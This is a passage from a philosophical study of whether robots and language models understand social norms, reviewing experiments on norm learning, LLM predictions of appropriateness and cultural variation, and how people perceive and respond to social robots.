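Even if Hakli and Mäkelä are right, their argument concerns responsibility. They grant the robot consciousness, moral reasoning and the ability to recognise normative reasons and follow rules, so their argument doesn't show that it lacks understanding. In their main example, Beth still understands philosophy and the norms of her profession, such as crediting other people's ideas, after she is brainwashed. Her new devotion to work may not be her own, but her beliefs about what her colleagues expect are still about those colleagues, and she acts on them.

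The objection to the robot therefore fails if "of one's own" means "autonomously acquired". That reading makes premise 3 more plausible, at least for values that a system can't revise, but it makes premise 2 false, because Beth understands norms without having acquired her values autonomously. To keep premise 2 plausible, a critic has to return to the question of whether the robot's states are about anything in their own right, and a history of manipulation doesn't settle that question.

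A follower of Brandom might resist this separation, because if understanding a norm means being able to answer for one's conduct, an agent who isn't fit to be held responsible may seem unable to understand norms. But answering for something in Brandom's sense means giving reasons and accepting corrections, which is different from deserving blame. If Beth misses a friend's birthday dinner to finish a paper and the friend asks why, Beth can explain, apologise and promise to come next year, even if the dean is to blame for her priorities.

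## What tests of norm competence show

An agent can understand norms without having chosen its values, but that leaves open whether any existing machine does understand them. Brandl and Esken concluded in 2017 that there was no evidence in sight that robots did. New evidence could overturn that conclusion. Searle's version of the objection is harder to test, because the man in the Chinese room already gives perfect answers and, in Searle's view, still doesn't understand Chinese.

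### Norms written as rules

The simplest way to give a robot a norm is to write it down. Ribino and Lodato describe a robot on its way to collect a packet from a post office. Its norms are to greet people it meets, to say "I'm sorry" if it bumps into someone and to give up its seat to the elderly. A collision triggers the apology, and the robot interrupts its plan to apologise. If the apology depends only on the collision, the robot would also apologise to a person who had just shoved it.

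Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, wanted robots to have something closer to what people have. They define a norm as an instruction to perform or avoid a type of action in a given context, provided that enough people in a community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it. These two provisos correspond roughly to Bicchieri's empirical and normative expectations. One way they write a norm is

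N = D(A, C),

where A is an action, C is a context and D is a "deontic operator", which marks the action as required, forbidden or permitted. In the robot's case, A is walking between two people, C is a room in which they are talking, and D forbids it. The formula "if C, then D(A)" looks more natural, but in standard logic an if-statement is true whenever its first half is false. In an empty room, it would then be true that if two people are talking, the robot must drive between them.

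Norms also differ in strength, so Malle and colleagues let D take any value from 0 for a prohibition, through 0.5 for a free choice, to 1 for a requirement. A robot might store 0.2 for walking between people who are talking, which is closer to "frowned upon" than to "forbidden", and 0.95 for bringing a first-aid kit by the shortest route. If the two norms conflict, bringing the kit takes priority. The robot also needs an estimate of how many people comply, and a way to organise its norms so that it can retrieve the right ones in each place. When the researchers asked people which norms applied in everyday scenes, such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95 per cent of the norms they named were specific to the scene.

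Learning such norms by watching is difficult. On a hot beach, many people eat ice cream and many queue for it, but only the queueing follows a norm. Prohibitions are harder still, because compliance usually produces no visible behaviour. The robot could watch a room for a week without seeing anybody walk between two people talking, and its observations would not show whether people were avoiding the gap or had no reason to use it.

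The definitions in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* also include premise 1, that following a norm requires understanding it. An agent represents a norm only if it knows that enough people follow the instruction and demand this of each other. It complies with the norm only if it tries to follow the instruction because of these facts. A route planner with a fixed penalty meets neither condition.

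*That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) describes a robot that learns from people's objections. It can hold rules such as "forbid trash if ownedBy any", which stops it from throwing away anything that someone owns. It also stores the probability that each object belongs to each person it knows. If Alexis is the only person it knows and it is 75 per cent sure that a wallet is hers, the rule applies to the wallet with a strength of 0.75. The robot will not throw the wallet away if that strength exceeds a threshold its user has set.

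When someone stops the robot from throwing an object away, it stores a prohibition for that object and looks for a general rule that covers it but not the objects people have let it throw away. It also revises its estimate of who owns the object, using Bayes' rule:

P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden).

Suppose the robot assigns a 0.3 probability to a can belonging to Xuan, and ownership is the only reason it has for keeping things. Before Xuan objects, the probability of a prohibition is then also 0.3, so the objection raises the probability of ownership to 1 × 0.3 / 0.3 = 1. If the robot also has a rule against throwing away red things, and assigns a 0.5 probability to the can being red, the probability of a prohibition before the objection is 1 − (0.7 × 0.5) = 0.65. The objection then raises the probability of ownership only to 0.3 / 0.65, or about 0.46.

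In a demonstration, Xuan stopped the robot from throwing an object away, and the robot later refused to throw it away when Jake asked. The post office robot could not do this, because it requires applying something learned from one person to another person's request. A critic can reply that the programmers supplied the term "ownedBy" and decided what it stands for, so the term's aboutness is derived. The robot also has no record of what Xuan expects or why people mind losing their things.

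### The letter and the spirit

In *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, Arnold and Scheutz argue that the "spirit" of a norm often escapes any rigid interpretation. They don't think learning from data alone solves the problem, and they recommend combining it with common-sense inference. An earlier paper, *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018), uses a scenario to show how learning from behaviour can go wrong. A robot should care for an ailing person only while that person wants care. The person occasionally gives or withdraws consent, and each signal stands until the next one.

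Kasenberg and colleagues simulated correct behaviour and gave the record to a standard learning method, which infers what rewards an agent is pursuing. The method assumes that the best action depends only on the current situation, but at most moments that situation contains no signal. In all 500 trials, the resulting robot did the wrong thing between 30 and 70 per cent of the time, either caring without consent or withholding care the person wanted. Designers could add a memory of the last signal, but Kasenberg and colleagues reply that designers would already have to know the norm to know what the robot should remember. Their own method searches for a rule in a logic that can express "until".

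A robot can follow the correct rule and still fail to serve the purpose of consent. Suppose a patient waves the robot away while she is buttoning her shirt, then falls, breaks her hip and cannot speak. Under the rule, the robot must keep its distance until she signals again. A nurse would realise that the patient had refused help only with her buttons. Defenders of the interacting automaton objection can fairly say that the robot matches the norm without grasping it. But the example shows only that this one rule leaves out the norm's purpose. A language model is a better candidate for taking that purpose into account, because it was trained on many texts about why patients refuse help.

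Kasenberg and colleagues also argue that an observer can usefully describe the behaviour of an agent that only maximises a reward in terms of norms, and they compare this to Dennett's intentional stance. Critics can object to interpretationists that if a norm can describe such an agent's behaviour well, a good description does not show that the agent represents any norm.

### Predicting what people find appropriate

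Language models contain far more information about everyday norms than anyone could write down for a robot. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. Each of 555 Americans had rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The study asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for each scenario.

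GPT-4.5's estimates differed from the group average by 0.68 points on average, less than any participant's own ratings did. When the researchers rounded the estimates to whole numbers, like the participants' ratings, the model still beat 553 of the 555 participants. On the same measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7 per cent of participants, GPT-5 97.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 96 per cent.

This comparison favours the models, because only they were asked to estimate the average. A woman who sees nothing wrong with crying on a bus is not mistaken just because most people disagree with her. Strimling and colleagues answer that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting their impression of a shared standard. A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), addresses the problem more directly by having 320 people estimate the average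 too. The six models still clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme answers, as if each behaviour had to be simply right or wrong, but their mistakes differed, so averaging their estimates helped a great deal. Averaging the models' estimates helped little because the models tended to make the same mistakes.

The models share some mistakes. For example, GPT-4.5 rated mumbling at the cinema 1.27, whereas people rated it 4.00. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the model's rating reflected the bad reputation of mumbling in general and didn't account for it being the least disturbing way to speak during a film. GPT-4.5 also rated reading in church 2.73, whereas people, who were probably thinking of hymns and prayers, rated it 6.43. These mistakes may be failures to understand the point of a norm, or they may be misreadings of very short descriptions. A low rating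 would be correct if "reading in church" meant reading a novel during the sermon.

The results count against the view that only a participant in social life could acquire such detailed knowledge of what people find appropriate. They are weaker evidence against premise 1. Winch would point out that predicting a judgement, even with a perfect score, isn't the same as grasping its point, and that an anthropologist can predict a community's judgements without following its norms.

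In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) propose that people, like language models, act by completing patterns, in effect by working out what someone like them does in a situation like this. If they are right, a critic can't dismiss a model merely because it completes patterns. However, they model people on language models from the start, so the resemblance is an assumption of their theory, not a finding about people.

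### Norms in unfamiliar places

Someone who understands social norms expects them to vary between societies. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate how people in 90 societies had rated 150 scenarios in a survey of more than 25,000 people. On average, the models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size.

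They were also poor at identifying which societies were more tolerant of a given behaviour. The correlation between their estimates and the survey, averaged over the scenarios, was between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. They did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar. Prompts in the local language helped only a little. No model reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whether prompted in English or Arabic. When the prompt named no society, each model's answers closely resembled its answers for the United States.

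A model that expects norms to be much the same everywhere resembles a robot that keeps making its detour in the office where everyone cuts through. This fits the criticism that models have absorbed one society's manners without grasping that norms depend on local expectations. But the mistakes could also come from ignorance of particular societies. Most people would probably do badly at ranking 90 countries by their tolerance of newspaper reading, and we would not conclude that they failed to understand norms. The survey also relied on convenience samples, most of them dominated by students, so some of the measured differences may not hold for whole societies.

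A more informative test would give a model evidence about an unfamiliar place and check whether its judgement changes. Researchers could describe a week in an office where everyone walks between people who are talking and nobody minds, then ask the model about doing so there. They could then change one detail, for example by making the talkers frown. If a model changed its answer only when the expectations changed, across many invented communities, it would be hard to say that it had merely memorised American etiquette. This would weaken Brandl and Esken's claim about the evidence, though Searle would still describe the model's performance as symbol manipulation, only more skilful.

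### Using a norm without a reminder

People can also know a norm and fail to apply it. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab et al., 2026) tests this with ambiguous requests. Someone in a kitchen says "Can you pass me a mug?" with three mugs nearby, one clean and two with leftover coffee. A considerate assistant passes the clean one if she wants a drink, but if she is washing up after an event, she probably means a dirty one. The assistant needs a norm to choose correctly, though the request doesn't mention one.

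The researchers wrote 120 such scenes and kept the 51 in which the object favoured by the norm was people's most common choice or tied for it. They then generated 9,000 variants by changing the objects and settings. GPT-4.1 chose correctly in 57 per cent of cases from the description alone, and in 99.6 per cent when the researchers added a formal description of the scene and a list of the norms. These additions raised the average over all 12 models from 44 to 71 per cent, but adding the formal description without the norms made almost no difference.

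Abrams and colleagues conclude that models have little inherent knowledge of implicit norms but can follow them when someone provides them. The scores should be read with caution because people also disagreed on the answers. Even in the scenes the researchers kept, between 31 and 65 per cent of people's answers, depending on the norm, named only the favoured object, so a model's score of 57 per cent may reflect real ambiguity. The near-perfect score is also less impressive than it looks, because the list provided to the model contained the norms from which the researchers had derived the correct answers. It shows that GPT-4.1 could apply a norm literally, but the scenes gave it little opportunity to recognise an exception. The models tested are also now old.

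Researchers could test more directly whether models act on the norms they state by asking a model which norm applies in a situation, then separately putting it in that situation and observing what it does. Consistency alone would not convince a critic. Engineers could combine the robot's fixed penalty with a recording that says "One should not walk between people who are talking", and its words would always match its conduct. The evidence would be stronger if the same new fact changed both its words and its conduct. Suppose the two talkers tell the robot that they are actors rehearsing a scene in which strangers keep passing between them. The robot should now say that it may pass, and then pass. If it said so but still went around them, its words and its driving would have different sources.

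It isn't always clear which norms a model should act on. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports an experiment with the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide some money with another. For at least eight of the 11 possible splits, people rated the same division as less appropriate when a language model made it on someone's behalf than when a human did. A model that has learned only what people expect of each other may therefore misjudge how they want it to act.

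### Correcting others and accepting correction

Correcting someone requires a sense of when a correction is welcome. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), including Bicchieri, study "metanorms", the norms for responding when somebody breaks a norm. They chose 450 everyday violations from an existing collection and asked 871 people how the offender and various observers would feel, and what the observers would and should do. They put the same questions to six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus.

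People expected observers' reactions to depend on their relationship to the offender. They chose "do nothing" 22 per cent of the time for family and close friends, 38 per cent for coworkers and acquaintances, and 60 per cent for strangers. The models predicted too much gossip and confrontation. GPT-5.2 and the other closed models predicted more restraint from strangers, but predictions were still least reliable for this group. When the question changed from what observers would do to what they should do, the models' answers shifted from gossip to telling the offender off, while people still preferred restraint.

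In the running example, a robot with such expectations might reproach every visitor who cut between Amira and Jonas. It would enforce a real norm but break another, because a stranger has little standing to scold people. The fifth requirement Fernández Castro and colleagues set for a social agent is that it judge and regulate behaviour by norms. Meeting that requirement therefore takes more than objecting whenever somebody breaks a rule.

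Rai and colleagues found that "should" was harder for the models than "would". They connect this to Bicchieri's distinction between expecting people to do something and believing that people think it ought to be done. Their results don't establish their conclusion that current models lack the idea that sanctions depend on what others expect. As they suggest themselves, a wrong estimate of how often strangers intervene may reflect what people write about, because outrage produces more text than restraint does. Someone who knew offices only from television dramas might also expect too many confrontations, but she would still understand that reactions depend on expectations.

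Predicting a correction is different from making one, so a critic can treat even an accurate prediction as another example of the anthropologist's knowledge. Tan and colleagues' robot does better in one respect, because it accepted Xuan's objection and then held Jake to it. Three-year-olds similarly hold a puppet to the rules of a new game. But the robot could not ask whether Xuan had a good reason, so it would have accepted any objection.

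Researchers could test this ability in a language model that controls a robot. One person tells it to stop going round conversations because the detour distracts the talkers, and another gives the same order with an obviously irrelevant reason. If its conduct changes equally in both cases, it is responding to the order and not to the reason. If its conduct changes only in response to the good reason, and the model can also point out a mistake in somebody else's reason, it does much of what Brandom requires. Fenoglio would still deny that the model was accountable, on the grounds that no behaviour can give a system a position in a practice. That denial does not depend on the test's result, so it must rest on the argument about institutions.

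### Conventions among language models

If models correct and adapt to one another, they might develop norms without people. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes an experiment in which 24 copies of the same model play a naming game. The program repeatedly picks two of them at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees a record of its last five games but isn't told that it belongs to a larger group.

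The groups nevertheless settled on a single letter. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Llama 3 did so within about 15 rounds of play, and Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. The researchers then made some agents always use a different letter. These agents had to make up between 2 and 67 per cent of the group to overturn an established convention, depending on the model and the letter.

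The groups also developed preferences that single agents did not start with. When Llama 3.1 agents could choose only between Q and M, they chose each about equally often in their first game but favoured M by the third. This happened because they treated the two letters differently when responding to earlier results. After one sequence of two failures, an agent chose M 85 per cent of the time, but after the same sequence with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Differences like this accumulated as the agents played each other.

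These are conventions, but not social norms as Bicchieri defines them. Neither player loses anything by agreeing, so there is no conflict of interest for a norm to manage. Agents can't reproach each other for using the wrong letter, and the penalty comes from the rules of the game. The agreement also has a simpler explanation. Ashery and colleagues show that a minimal mathematical model, whose agents only remember words and try to match them, produces much the same course of events. If agents that simple can reach a convention, reaching one isn't evidence of understanding.

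An experiment would be more relevant if an agent could gain by breaking the convention and others could give up points to punish that agent. Critics would then ask whether the agents were punishing breaches of the convention or just anyone who had made them lose points. The same ambiguity arises when a chimpanzee attacks a thief.

Other simulations model richer societies but provide weaker evidence. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 studies that use language models to simulate social behaviour. In one, researchers tried to model how norms emerge and enter agents' plans in a small simulated society. In another, agents in the video game Minecraft spread cultural ideas and a religion. They found that 15 of the 35 studies relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether the behaviour seemed believable, and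 some asked a language model to judge. Most studies ran their simulation only once, although the same prompt can produce different results. In one simulation of Reddit, the agents showed stronger herd behaviour than people do.

Larooij and Törnberg mainly worry about using such simulations to draw conclusions about human societies. Ashery and colleagues partly escape this criticism because they study the agents for their own sake and ran their experiments many times. The criticism also limits what the simulations can show about understanding, however. An observer who reads that one agent told off another for littering may see a norm at work, much as people see a triangle chasing a circle. Larooij and Törnberg add that models may reproduce events from their training texts instead of developing the new ones researchers want. The agent that complains about litter may only be continuing a familiar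 kind of story, and watching the town for longer would not show whether it is.

### Looking inside

Block's lookup table shows that good behaviour can come from the wrong kind of process, so some critics will want to know what happens inside the machine. If a robot stores written rules, anyone can inspect them. According to *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, an agent with explicit norms can cite them to justify its actions, even when those norms conflict. An agent that has only learned which actions to take has no such norms to cite, so it cannot give a genuine explanation.

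Tan and colleagues' robot is explicit in this sense. It refuses because of its stored prohibitions and rules, and it would obey Jake if someone deleted all those that cover the object. Few people would conclude that it understands property. An internal state that represents a norm and drives behaviour is not enough for understanding, at least if the programmers chose what the state means.

Nobody wrote a language model's norms, but it can produce a reason for anything it does, and that reason may have had no part in causing the behaviour. A model controlling the robot could give consideration as the reason it went round Amira and Jonas, when an internal state tracking obstacles had caused the detour. The Othello experiment shows that researchers can sometimes read a trained model's representation of its subject from its internal activity. To do the same for norms, they would have to find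 a state that tracks what people expect of each other, which is harder to define than the colour of a square.

Tests of mindreading have the same problem when they rely on answers alone. Larooij and Törnberg review a study in which agents had to reason about what other agents were secretly thinking, and human judges marked their answers. A correct answer shows that the agent had the information it needed in some form, but not that it represented the other agent's belief separately from the facts.

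A test could separate the two by giving Amira and Jonas different beliefs. Suppose Amira thinks the conversation is over, but Jonas is only pausing to find a photograph on his phone. Researchers would look for an internal state of the model that tracks Jonas's expectation rather than Amira's or what is actually happening. They would then alter that state while leaving the description of the scene unchanged. If the robot then drove through the gap, and altering other states didn't make it do so, the represented expectation would be one of the causes of its detour. The researchers would have to repeat the test with other norms and other people, because a state that tracks Jonas's expectation here might track something else elsewhere, just as a few correct sums fit both plus and quus.

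A positive result would be the strongest reply so far to the claim that the robot has no states about anyone's expectations. It would also count heavily against premise 3 when combined with an account such as teleosemantics, on which training can give a state its own content. Brandl and Esken could no longer say that there was no evidence, though they might still ask whether the model took Jonas's expectation as binding on itself. Searle could accept the result and reply that it shows only how the program works.

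## What people take social robots to be, and whether the simulation wrongs them

If the interacting automaton objection is right, the robot that goes around Amira and Jonas only matches the norm, and when it says "Excuse me", nobody is asking to be excused. Amira may know this and still answer "Of course". Either she is confused about what the robot is, or she is doing something other than treating it as a person. The difference matters because a robot that gets such answers from confused people seems worse than one that people merely play along with.

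### Robots as depictions

People talk to robots as if they were social agents, although they know that robots are machines. Clark and Fischer (2023) call this the "social artifact puzzle" in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*. They propose that people treat a social robot as a depiction of an agent, much as they treat a hand puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy.

On this account, a depiction involves three linked scenes. In Michelangelo's *David*, the "base scene" is a piece of marble more than five metres tall in a gallery in Florence. The "depiction proper" consists of the features of the marble that viewers take to represent something, such as its shape but not its surface damage. The "scene depicted" is what viewers imagine, David preparing to fight Goliath. Viewers also connect the scenes part by part, so that a lump of marble is the statue's right hand, and the statue's hand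 stands for a hand of flesh and blood. A visitor can point at the same object and truthfully call it marble from Carrara, a statue by Michelangelo, or David.

A robot likewise has metal and plastic parts, some of its shapes, movements and sounds depict a character, and people imagine that character. They imagine it in the room with them, not somewhere else like a character in a play, so it can do real things. When a man, Ben, kicks a ball back and forth with the humanoid robot Asimo, the ball really moves. Ben gets engrossed in the game with the character but still knows that Asimo is an artefact, just as a theatre audience is horrified when Hamlet stabs Polonius but does not call an ambulance.

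The best evidence for this account is how quickly people change perspective. In one recorded encounter that Clark and Fischer describe, a robot called Smooth offered water to three Danish adults, a woman they call Beth and two men. When Smooth said "Cheers!" in English, Beth raised her glass and said "Cheers" back, though the robot had no arms and could not drink. She then laughed and spoke to the men in Danish while still smiling at the robot, which would have been very impolite in front of a person who had been speaking English. If she had been toasting a character, she could stop playing along at any moment without excluding anyone.

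People also differ in whether they play along. When a robot greeted them, 97 per cent of participants returned the greeting in one study, 78 per cent in the lobby of a Danish concert hall, and 40 per cent in a laboratory study with a robotic wheelchair. In one experiment, Sony's robot dog Aibo asked people how they were. One woman said she was good, asked the same in return and laughed, while a man paused for two seconds and told it to go straight. Aibo's owners seem to hold both perspectives for years. On an online forum, one described it as part of the family, yet 75 per cent of the postings contained words such as "battery", "toy" or "computer".

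These observations show that people can think of a robot in more than one way, but they are weaker evidence that one of these ways is pretence. Parents coo at a baby and then discuss it in front of it, but nobody thinks the cooing was addressed to a fictional character. Veit and Browning (2023), in *Social robots and the intentional stance*, explain the same behaviour without fiction, as a choice between Dennett's intentional stance and his design stance. Clark and Fischer (2023), in *On depicting social agents*, reply that people can take such a stance on their own, whereas interpreting a depiction requires them to work out what its makers meant them to see. Beth did have to recognise that Smooth was meant to be serving drinks, but people also work out what the makers of a lift meant by its buttons, and this involves no pretence.

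### Responses that come too fast

Byron Reeves argues, against Clark and Fischer, that many reactions to robots are too quick for people to have interpreted a depiction first. When a dinosaur appears on screen, viewers' hearts pound and palms sweat before they remind themselves that it is only a film. Similarly, people become physiologically aroused when they touch a robot, and they judge its warmth and competence within seconds. Seibt adds that a robot's movements trigger many of the same preconscious mechanisms as a human's. She sees no reason to think that, at this level, people process human movements as social but a robot's movements only as depictions of social ones.

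Clark and Fischer reply that imagining can be fast too. The audience has to imagine Hamlet stabbing Polonius at the moment the actor lunges, so the process must be largely automatic. A strong feeling also doesn't show that people have forgotten the fiction. When researchers showed 150 students a five-minute clip from the film *Steel Magnolias*, about a fifth of them cried. Their sadness was real, but it was about a grieving mother in the story, not the actress. In another experiment, adults who watched a man punch and choke a small dinosaur robot reported more pity for it than those who watched him stroke it. Clark and Fischer take this to be real pity for the character.

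Clark and Fischer are right that fast reactions are compatible with their account. But such reactions give it little support, because a viewer's heart might pound whether she took the dinosaur for an image or for an animal. Her staying in her seat is better evidence, since it suggests that she knew all along that it was an image. With robots, even what people do next may not show what they believe. If the robot drives towards Amira and she steps back, she does so because a heavy machine is about to hit her foot, not because she is pretending to make room for a character. Stepping back makes sense whatever she believes about the robot's mind.

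Several commentators claim that people see robots as real social agents. Clark and Fischer answer that seeing something as a real agent implies that it isn't one. This doesn't follow, since a visitor may see a sentry as a real soldier and be right. They also define a genuine social agent as a living being that can interact socially with humans, which excludes robots. Their account may correctly describe what people do with robots if the "interacting automaton" objection is right, but it gives no reason to accept that objection.

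### Whether a greeting can stay inside a fiction

Seibt's main argument against treating these interactions as fiction concerns actions such as greeting and promising. An actor playing Romeo promises Juliet that he will return the following night. This commits Romeo, but the actor has committed himself only to playing the part. One might think that Jonas's promises to the robot are equally harmless. Seibt disagrees, for the following reason:

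1. By convention, certain behaviour in certain circumstances counts as a greeting or a promise, whatever the person privately intends.
2. Somebody who behaves as if he were greeting or promising produces exactly this behaviour.
3. He has therefore greeted or promised, even if he meant only to pretend.

A man who promises with his fingers crossed behind his back has still promised. By contrast, a girl doesn't make her doll a child by treating it as one, because whether something is a child doesn't depend on how people treat it. Suppose the robot asks Jonas to move his bag out of the doorway and he says he will do it in a minute. On Seibt's view, he has committed himself to moving it and can't excuse himself later by saying he was only playing along.

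However, the actor playing Romeo also says the words of a promise, and they don't bind him because everyone in the theatre understands that they are watching a play. Clark and Fischer could argue that people share a similar understanding about robots. Seibt therefore also needs to claim that people have no such understanding about a robot at work. This is plausible in the office, where the bag really blocks the doorway and nobody has announced a performance. In her commentary on Clark and Fischer, Seibt points out that a rescue robot can issue commands on behalf of those who sent it, but not as Hamlet. The claim that there is no shared understanding is less plausible when a child promises a robot dog a trip to the moon.

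Another difficulty is that if only behaviour counts, the robot should be able to make promises too. Seibt avoids this conclusion because she thinks the full concept of a social action also includes conditions on what the agent intends and understands. Jonas understands promises, so other people can hold him to his words even when he didn't mean them. If the objection is right, the robot doesn't understand promises, and only the people responsible for it can be held to its words. Seibt's argument therefore doesn't refute the objection, but it counts against the comforting thought that nothing people say to a robot matters because none of it is real.

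### What people say they believe

One way to find out whether people are pretending is to ask them, as Kahn and colleagues did in 2012. Their 90 participants, aged nine to 15, spent a quarter of an hour with a humanoid robot called Robovie and then answered 40 questions about it. Sixty per cent said that Robovie had feelings, and 89 per cent said that a person could sell it, so at least 49 per cent said both. Asked whether Robovie was a living being, 14 per cent said yes, 48 per cent said no, and 38 per cent did not commit to either answer. One participant called it "half living, half not".

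Some researchers have suggested that people need a new category for artefacts that seem to think and feel. Clark and Fischer think existing categories are enough. "Robovie" can refer to the machine, which a person can sell, or to the character, who has feelings, and the questions did not distinguish between them. This explains the pattern well, but so does a new category whose members have feelings and can be sold. The answers may also be less settled than they look as percentages. Matthew Rueben, another commentator, points out that participants may not have reflected on how they think about a robot until they read a survey question.

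Adults' judgements can be equally hard to interpret. In a study by Gray, Gray and Wegner, people rated a robot called Kismet low on experience, which includes hunger, pain and fear, but moderate on agency, which includes self-control and memory. They had read a description in which Kismet observes social signals and replies with signals of "his own". Clark and Fischer argue that this describes the character, and that people would have rated Kismet's machinery differently. The ratings therefore may not show that people place robots in a distinctive category somewhere between animals and tools.

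The philosopher Edoardo Datteri thinks that researchers should study what people actually believe about robots' minds, because the same remark can express very different beliefs. Suppose Jonas nods at the robot and says, "It knows we're talking." Datteri's taxonomy includes at least the following possibilities:

| Stance | What Jonas believes |
|---|---|
| Realism | The robot really knows that he and Amira are talking |
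| Eliminativism | The robot does not know this |
| Reductionism | The robot is in some physical or computational state that makes the remark reasonable, for example because its software has classified the pair as "talking" |
| Fictionalism | The robot knows this in a story that he and Amira are making up |
| Agnosticism | Nothing either way about whether the robot knows |

Some of these attitudes are compatible. Jonas could think that the robot knows nothing and that, in the story, it knows a great deal. Datteri treats instrumentalism separately because it is a decision, not a belief. Jonas may decide to treat the robot as if it had knowledge so that he can predict where it will go, just as someone may accept a premise for the sake of argument without believing it. Datteri counts Clark and Fischer's account as a form of fictionalism.

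The taxonomy helps identify who is at risk of being deceived. If the objection is right, Jonas has a false belief only if he is a realist. A fictionalist who apologises to the robot has made no mistake, and neither has an engineer who says it "knows" something and means that a variable has changed. We therefore can't learn how many people are mistaken by counting apologies or remarks like Jonas's.

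*Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026), an online survey of 200 American adults conducted in April 2026, has a similar limitation. Of the participants, 63.5 per cent agreed that current AI agents have social intelligence, and only two people denied that any AI agent could have it. When participants described what makes an agent seem socially intelligent, they mostly mentioned things it does, such as managing a conversation (36 per cent) or recognising emotions (29.5 per cent). Following social norms came up in 14.5 per cent of the answers.

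Participants rated eight statements about AI agents and agreed least with the statement that agents act with purpose and follow their own intentions. They split almost evenly between agreement, disagreement and neutrality. Many people apparently call a machine socially intelligent without attributing intentions to it, which is roughly how a defender of the objection would want them to use the term. But about a third agreed that AI agents have intentions of their own. Unless they were speaking loosely, these participants are realists, and they are mistaken if the objection is right. The survey is weaker evidence about robots, since 72.5 per cent of participants had never used one, and nearly everyone who had met an agent they considered socially intelligent was thinking of a chatbot.

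### Deception and the loss of real connection

If the objection is right, the robot can't lie to Amira, because it has no intention to mislead her, but the people who design, sell or deploy it can. Clark and Fischer call these people the "authorities" behind the robot, and suggest that users already look to them when something goes wrong. If Asimo dented Ben's car, he would seek damages from them and not from the character. Clark and Fischer also say that it would be deceptive to present robots as anything other than artefacts that depict agents. On their view, an honestly presented robot, like a puppet, deceives nobody. But everyone knows that a puppet has a puppeteer, whereas a robot's controls are hidden. Clark and Fischer concede that some users may have no idea who is responsible for what it does.

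Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with computers, has a different worry, which doesn't depend on anyone having a false belief. She fears that the performance of connection may come to seem "connection enough". Seibt explains how this could undermine our criticism of a friend who asks how we are and doesn't listen to the answer. The criticism assumes that someone who asks ought to have some interest in the reply. People who spend years with machines that have no such interest may come to think that saying the right words is enough. Amira, for example, might stop minding that Jonas asks about her weekend and doesn't listen, after enough robots have asked her the same question.

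This could happen even if Amira knew exactly how the robots worked, so honest labelling would not prevent it. But it is a prediction, and there is some reason to doubt it. Shop assistants have recited "Have a nice day" for decades, and most people can still tell this from a friend's good wishes. The worry is fairly common, however. In Mathur and colleagues' survey, 16.5 per cent of participants said that socially intelligent AI might reduce or distort human connection, which tied with data privacy as the most frequent concern. Another 36.5 per cent reported no concerns. Participants were also more willing to welcome such agents for other people than to seek them out for themselves, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of this gap may reflect misgivings, although a person who doesn't need a robot to watch over an elderly parent can also be glad that others have one.

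Sebastian Nähr-Wagener has described a danger more specific to care. *Theory and Practice of Sociosensitive and Socioactive Systems*, which he co-wrote with Bellon, Eyssel and others, explains that good nursing often depends on patients saying what they feel and want. A patient whose carer is a robot may find that it can't do anything with what she tells it, so she stops trying. If most of her interactions are with such machines, she may eventually no longer think wishes and feelings like these are worth having. The book calls this "self-reification", meaning that she comes to treat herself as a thing. It concludes that care robots should assist care workers, particularly with bureaucratic tasks, and should not take over relationships with patients.

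Nähr-Wagener's danger arises when a machine responds badly, and Turkle's when it responds well enough to satisfy people. If a patient said "I'm frightened of the operation," a scripted robot might read out the lunch menu, and she would soon give up. A robot with a language model would probably say something kind and relevant, and she might then confide in it more than in anyone else. That would reduce Nähr-Wagener's danger and increase Turkle's.

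But better conversation doesn't fully remove the danger Nähr-Wagener describes. A patient who says she is frightened may want somebody to explain the anaesthetic, ring her daughter or postpone the operation. If the robot comforts her and tells no one, her words have no effect outside the conversation. The hospital could have the robot tell a nurse what she says, but she might then say less for fear of who would hear it.

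### Feeling respected by a machine

Bellon and colleagues also make a case for socially sensitive machines, although they share many of the critics' doubts about what machines can do. A camera can measure how far apart Amira and Jonas are standing and which way they are facing. Taking this as a sign that they would rather not be interrupted requires interpretation, and Bellon and colleagues find it at least questionable whether anything that isn't alive could interpret. They are more definite that a technical system can never respect anyone, because it has no normative preferences of its own, and processing values that other people installed isn't the same as recognising somebody. This argument is close to premise 3 and faces the same difficulty, since people also get many of their values from others.

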